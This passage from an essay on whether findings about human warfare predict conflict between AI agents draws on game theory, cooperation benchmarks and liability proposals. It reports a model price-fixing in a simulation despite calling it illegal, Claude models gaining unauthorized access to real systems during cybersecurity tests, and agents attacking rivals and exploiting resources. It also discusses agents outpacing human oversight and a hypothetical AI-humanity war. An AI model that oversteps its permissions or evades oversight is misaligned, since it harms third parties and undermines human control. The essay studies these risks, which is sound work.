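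Some of the behavior came back in Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but then did it anyway. It also reasoned that it could avoid paying one customer because the customers were part of the simulation, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. Believing a situation is unreal seems to weaken some of the model's restraints and leave others in place. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, observes that Mythos becomes more performative and exploitative in less realistic settings. Simulations may therefore make agents look more aggressive than they would be in ordinary work.

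Role-play is clearly part of the explanation, but an agent that is role-playing can still have a conflict-prone disposition. By Manley and Wasserman's test, an agent has such a disposition if it plays the aggressor in a large share of varied disputes, wherever it learned to do so. If one sentence in the prompt can stop the aggression, the disposition is narrow and probably easier to correct.

An agent can do real damage, such as deleting someone's work, even if it thinks it is in a story. Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

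## Which human conditions carry over to AI agents

People fight more when food supplies are uncertain and attacks are safe, and less when elders, fines or a stronger power restrain raiders. The table shows each condition's closest counterpart among AI agents, whether the human finding carries over, and how the condition affects fighting between agents.

| Condition | Human finding | Nearest counterpart among AI agents | Does it carry over? | Effect on fighting |
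|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain supply | Fear of sudden shortages predicted war | Computing power or budgets that may run out | Partly | More, if agents hoard |
| Crowding | Injuries were more common where population was high | Many agents needing one file, account or customer | Partly, since agents can often work apart | More where they cannot leave |
| Cheap attack | Raiders attacked when they risked little | Deleting files or locking accounts | Yes | More |
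| Cost of losing | Weak groups avoided fights they expected to lose | Restoring a copy from a backup | Yes, but agents may lose far less | More fights, not always more damage |
| Revenge and collective liability | Feuds spread when any member of a group was a target | Blaming all copies for what one did | Unclear | Could go either way |
| Deciders who escape the costs | Elders urged young men to raid | Owners and deployers | Yes | More |
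| Memory, reputation, mediators, sanctions | Fines and negotiation kept herders at peace | Logs, agent identifiers, automatic contracts | Only if people build them | Less |
| A stronger third party | States stopped raids between tribes | Human overseers | Yes, while they can keep up | Less |

### Scarcity, crowding and cheap attacks

An AI agent may have reason to grab resources early if its access could end without warning, even though it does not get hungry. In a mild example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. Other assistants would then find the restaurants full and have a reason to book even earlier next time. Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the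 resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Abundant resources do not guarantee good behavior either. In the simulations in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents could exploit resources in ways that harmed people. Some models almost never did so, while others did it up to 36 times per simulation even when resources were abundant. Abundance may reduce harmful behavior only in agents that stop trying to get more. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed put once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Developers might therefore reduce conflict by giving agents tasks they can finish instead of telling them to get as much as possible.

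Crowding also works differently for AI agents. Thousands can run in one data center without affecting one another, so the risk of conflict depends on how many need the same thing. An operator can often prevent conflict over a program by giving each agent its own copy. Separating agents this way doesn't make them peaceful, but it is enough for many jobs. It fails when agents want something that nobody can duplicate, such as a contract.

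The finding about easy attacks carries over most directly. Yanomamö raiders may have to walk for days, whereas an agent with administrator rights can lock out a rival with one command. Distance usually weakens armies, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sees no obvious equivalent for AI. However, an operator can deny an agent access to its rivals' files, while nobody could make Nyangatom men physically unable to raid.

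### What an agent loses in a fight

Backups reduce *C*, the harm from losing a fight in the Hawk-Dove game, so they raise the stable share of hawks, *V*/*C*, where *V* is the value of the prize. The next table shows what happens when *V* is 4.

| Cost of losing a fight (*C*) | Encounters that lead to a fight | Average damage per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 64% | 3.2 |
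| 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

Damage is greatest when the harm from losing equals the value of the prize. Slightly better backups could therefore make conflict worse, while near-perfect backups could make it constant but almost harmless to the agents. Other people may still suffer, for example if two agents fighting over a server destroy a customer's records, which can't be recovered by restoring the agents.

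Selection depends on how much a fight harms the whole lineage. Suppose that restoring a beaten copy reduces its lineage's payoff by 0.5, but each fight also carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that the developer will withdraw a fighter's entire model, whose future is worth 5,000 in the same units. This risk lowers each fighter's expected payoff by 5 per fight, which has the same effect as raising *C* from 0.5 to 10.5. The stable share of hawks then falls from 100% to 38%. Developers can therefore make fighting unprofitable even for agents with perfect backups, if they can tell which models fought.

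### Revenge when everyone is a copy

Collective liability works differently among identical copies of an AI agent. A killer's cousin may have opposed the killing, but a copy with the same instructions as the attacker would probably have done the same thing, so avoiding or restraining every copy can be a sensible precaution. This makes less sense when copies have different instructions, as the three agents that fought over one program did.

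In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with other companies' agents, and one of the agents involved connects the home to a defense contractor's network. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one responsible. Punishing a different agent would not deter the one that made the connection.

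Their solution is a company that people own and AIs run. The company would hold the money and computing power its agents need, and agents could act for it only by using its digital certificate. A court could then fine the company without working out which copy was to blame. This is also collective liability, but a court sets the penalty, so it need not lead to a feud. Like an Enga death payment, a shared fine gives members of the group a reason to restrain one another. The fine would have less effect on an agent whose task ends tonight, since a penalty next year would not stop the agent from reaching its goal.

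AI agents have no murdered relatives to avenge, but they may still punish. *Outraged AI* (2025) compares how language models and people punish unfair splits, and concludes that the models put emotion ahead of cost. An agent that retaliated no matter how much it lost would be hard to deter by raising *C*.

### Owners and assigned goals

A company whose agent disrupts a competitor is much like an elder who stays home from a raid and takes a share of the captured livestock. Hunt and colleagues' model implies that if an owner receives the whole prize of 4 but bears only 1 of the 10 units lost in a defeat, the owner does best by always ordering a fight. An obedient agent keeps going, whereas human followers sometimes drop out, as some Yanomamö raiders did.

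Making owners pay for the damage their agents cause would help, but Arbel and colleagues think it is not enough, because owners may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to predict what the agents will do. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee. The comparison is imperfect because people can retrain or delete an agent without needing a penalty that deters it, though they have to find the agent first.

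An agent's goals usually come from someone else. This has no close human parallel, since even a soldier under orders has a life and interests apart from them. An owner can end an agent's fight by changing one instruction, leaving no grievance to settle. If the owner does nothing, however, the agent may continue long after exhaustion would have made people stop, perhaps until it runs out of time or money.

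### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Anthropic's researchers observe that agents enter a market with "no court to appeal to, and no colleague who remembers them." People can build substitutes for these, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several. Six language models, each instructed to maximize its own points, played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off.

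In some versions, agents met the same partner repeatedly or could look up a new partner's record. In others, they could agree on payments that depended on how each behaved, or let a mediator program choose for them after seeing exactly what it would do. The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | After selection for high earnings |
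|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partner's record, including its partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection for individual earnings produced nearly full cooperation when agents met repeatedly or had mediators or contracts. This is direct evidence against the claim that selection must favor the most ruthless agents. Without any of these arrangements, however, selection eliminated the most cooperative model, GPT-4o.

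However, the conditions were unusually favorable. The models themselves did not change, and none could attack another. The software also always enforced the contracts, whereas human peacemakers, such as those of the Kalinga, often fail to enforce agreements.

Reputation worked worst, which is a problem for agents that mostly meet strangers. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that others can learn which agents have behaved badly. Without identifiers, an agent could escape a bad record by taking a new name.

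### Human oversight

Human overseers resemble both the states that stopped tribal wars and the Malays, whose strength kept the Semai from fighting back. Agents that behave well only because people can shut them down are not at peace in Glowacki's sense, since their restraint depends on a threat. The Semai resisted when they thought they could win, so agents might become less restrained as they become harder to control. But overseers, unlike the Malays, can retrain the agents to prefer settling.

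AI agents' speed may weaken human oversight before their strength does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that one person already cannot supervise even a single agent working at machine speed, and that agents can create other agents without registering them. Hammond and colleagues describe how a US missile defense system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it to be right.

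In 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of fast trading algorithms, and exchanges temporarily halted trading. Agents that share a network may need similar automatic pauses to give people time to step in.

### Goldstein on the fragility of culture

Goldstein asks whether humanity would go to war with AI systems that had human-level abilities and goals that conflicted with humanity's. Like Fearon, he assumes that both sides would normally prefer a deal to a war. But he argues that peace among humans depends on fragile institutions and shared expectations that may not extend to AI, which he calls "the fragility of culture."

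He expects three problems to be unusually severe:

- **Judging strength:** People and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win, because there has never been such a war and benchmark scores reveal little about fighting ability.
- **Shifts in power:** AI abilities may grow suddenly, so people could not trust an AI to keep today's bargain once it was stronger.
- **Limiting a war:** Human enemies can often settle on obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so neither side could offer to spare the other's in return.

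Goldstein illustrates the last problem with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should limit the war only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will too. Stopping points that both sides recognize can provide that confidence.

This argument concerns conflict between AI and humanity, and parts of it are weaker for conflict between AI agents. Two copies of one model have the same abilities and can offer each other the same thing, such as leaving each other's files alone. File locks and access permissions give them obvious boundaries.

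Agents from different developers may have less in common. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass and another on Indian rules. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Sudden shifts in power are still dangerous when the rivals are AI agents. Goldstein cites Fearon's later argument that rational rivals may be able to keep bargaining while power shifts gradually, so abrupt shifts are more dangerous. A software update can make one agent much stronger overnight, which gives a rival that expects the update a reason to strike first.

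Goldstein thinks safety may depend on a very specific kind of culture that people evolved over a long time. A few small-scale societies, such as the Waorani, made peace quickly, which gives some reason for optimism. But the Waorani needed outsiders to make that peace possible, so their example is encouraging mainly if people are willing to do the same for AI agents.

### Code that rivals can read

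Unlike human rivals, who cannot read each other's minds, programs can read each other's code. Suppose an agent shows restraint if its rival's program is identical to its own, and otherwise sabotages the rival. In the earlier example of two companies choosing agents, each would earn 5 if both used this rule. A company that switched to a saboteur would trigger sabotage in return and earn only 2, so neither would switch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by replacing its program.

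The rule is fragile, since one extra space in one program would make the two programs sabotage each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analyzing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* they wrote programs that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But much of a language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights, which a rival can copy without understanding them. The rival would also need proof that the agent it inspected was the one running.

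Transparency has drawbacks even when it works. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that agents able to simulate one another can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also make new threats possible. To limit the damage, Clifton describes designing an AI to respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to threats against what its owner cares about. A rival could then threaten that act instead, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm.

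Commitments can also conflict with human oversight, because an agent's threat or promise may be most convincing when nobody can cancel it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a nuclear strike even if its leaders were dead. It was meant to deter an attack, but if it had started by mistake, people would have had little chance to stop it.

### Copies that act alike

The earlier raiding example assumed that 100 men, each with a 1% yearly chance of starting a raid, decided independently. Copies of a model decide much less independently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop."

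Suppose that 100 copies attack only after a rare event, such as a confusing software update. The event happens in one year in twenty and gives each copy a 20% chance of attacking. Each copy still has an average yearly chance of 1%, but the pattern is very different:

| | Independent | Shared trigger | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack in a year | 63% | 5% | 1% |
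| Average number of attacks in a year with any | 1.6 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of no attacks in ten years | 0.004% | 60% | 90% |

Peace lasts longer when copies of an AI agent act alike, but it breaks down much more severely. A long quiet period is also weaker evidence that the agents are safe. Human peacemakers usually deal with one or two offenders while everyone else stays calm, and they might not cope with 20 attacks at once. However, developers who find the cause can correct every copy at the same time.

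Similarity could also encourage restraint, because an agent may reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice. In the example of the two companies, restraint earns more on average if the other agent is more than 70% likely to make the same choice. But similar agents do not always reason like this. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, one selfish agent decided that another of its own type was its most dangerous rival and attacked it without provocation. The victim never struck back, and a coalition of other agents later killed the attacker.

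### Dispositions learned from human text

Even if selection never favors aggression, models may learn it from human writing. Hammond and colleagues give the examples of vengefulness and the common mistake of assuming that one side can gain only if the other loses. They also cite a study in which five language models ran simulated countries. All five escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

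In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points. The agents favored their own group, but the bias disappeared when they were told the other group was human. The researchers think the bias comes from human social data and that a learned norm about how to treat people suppresses it. If so, training models to be considerate toward people may not be enough to make them considerate toward other agents. But favoring one's own group is much milder than attacking another.

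Models can also be less suspicious than people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, why an insurance employee had reported misconduct by colleagues or kept quiet. The model suggested a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 0% to 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the employee in the story had a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. The study tested how a model explains a person's behavior rather than how the model itself would act, but it suggests that a model can seem peaceful because the situation it is given is neutral.

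Anthropic's researchers remark that models have inherited the content of human social history but not necessarily the dispositions it produced. They mainly mean social skills that help people cooperate. For example, the models they tested understood that sources can have their own motives but did not act on this without prompting. Models may also have missed any readiness to fight that human history produced. However, the results on group bias suggest that models do pick up some human dispositions, so the remark may apply to some traits more than others.

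Learned dispositions should be easier to change than evolved ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on text that differed only in what it said about AI. The finished models behaved worse when that text included more about misbehaving AI and better when it included more about well-behaved AI. The study did not test whether the models would fight one another. If the effect extends to conflict, stories about AI wars could make such wars slightly more likely, and developers could counter this by adding better examples to the training text.

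### The case against the comparison

Human raiders have bodies that can die. They want livestock, wives, status or revenge, and they descend from people who survived long enough to have children. None of this applies to AI agents, and developers or users usually decide which ones to copy. It can also be unclear what counts as a group. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself. The original and its copies could be one agent, 18 agents or parts of a larger team.

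These differences rule out many direct comparisons. We cannot predict how often software agents will fight from the share of skeletons with injuries in the Andes. Agents also have no conflict between generations over status. The finding that crowding predicts violence may not apply either, except where agents need the same thing.

Arguments about incentives carry over to AI agents better because they do not depend on having a body or an evolutionary history. Fearon's bargaining problems and the Hawk-Dove game require only that each side's choices respond to what it can gain or lose. The behavior of language-model agents under contracts and mediators shows that they often meet this condition, though some attack or refuse to attack almost regardless of the rewards.

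An AI agent's conduct, like a person's, also depends on its situation. Just as Turkana men raid only some of their neighbors, an agent that behaves peacefully in its developer's tests could fight on a network where attacks are easy and nobody enforces agreements.
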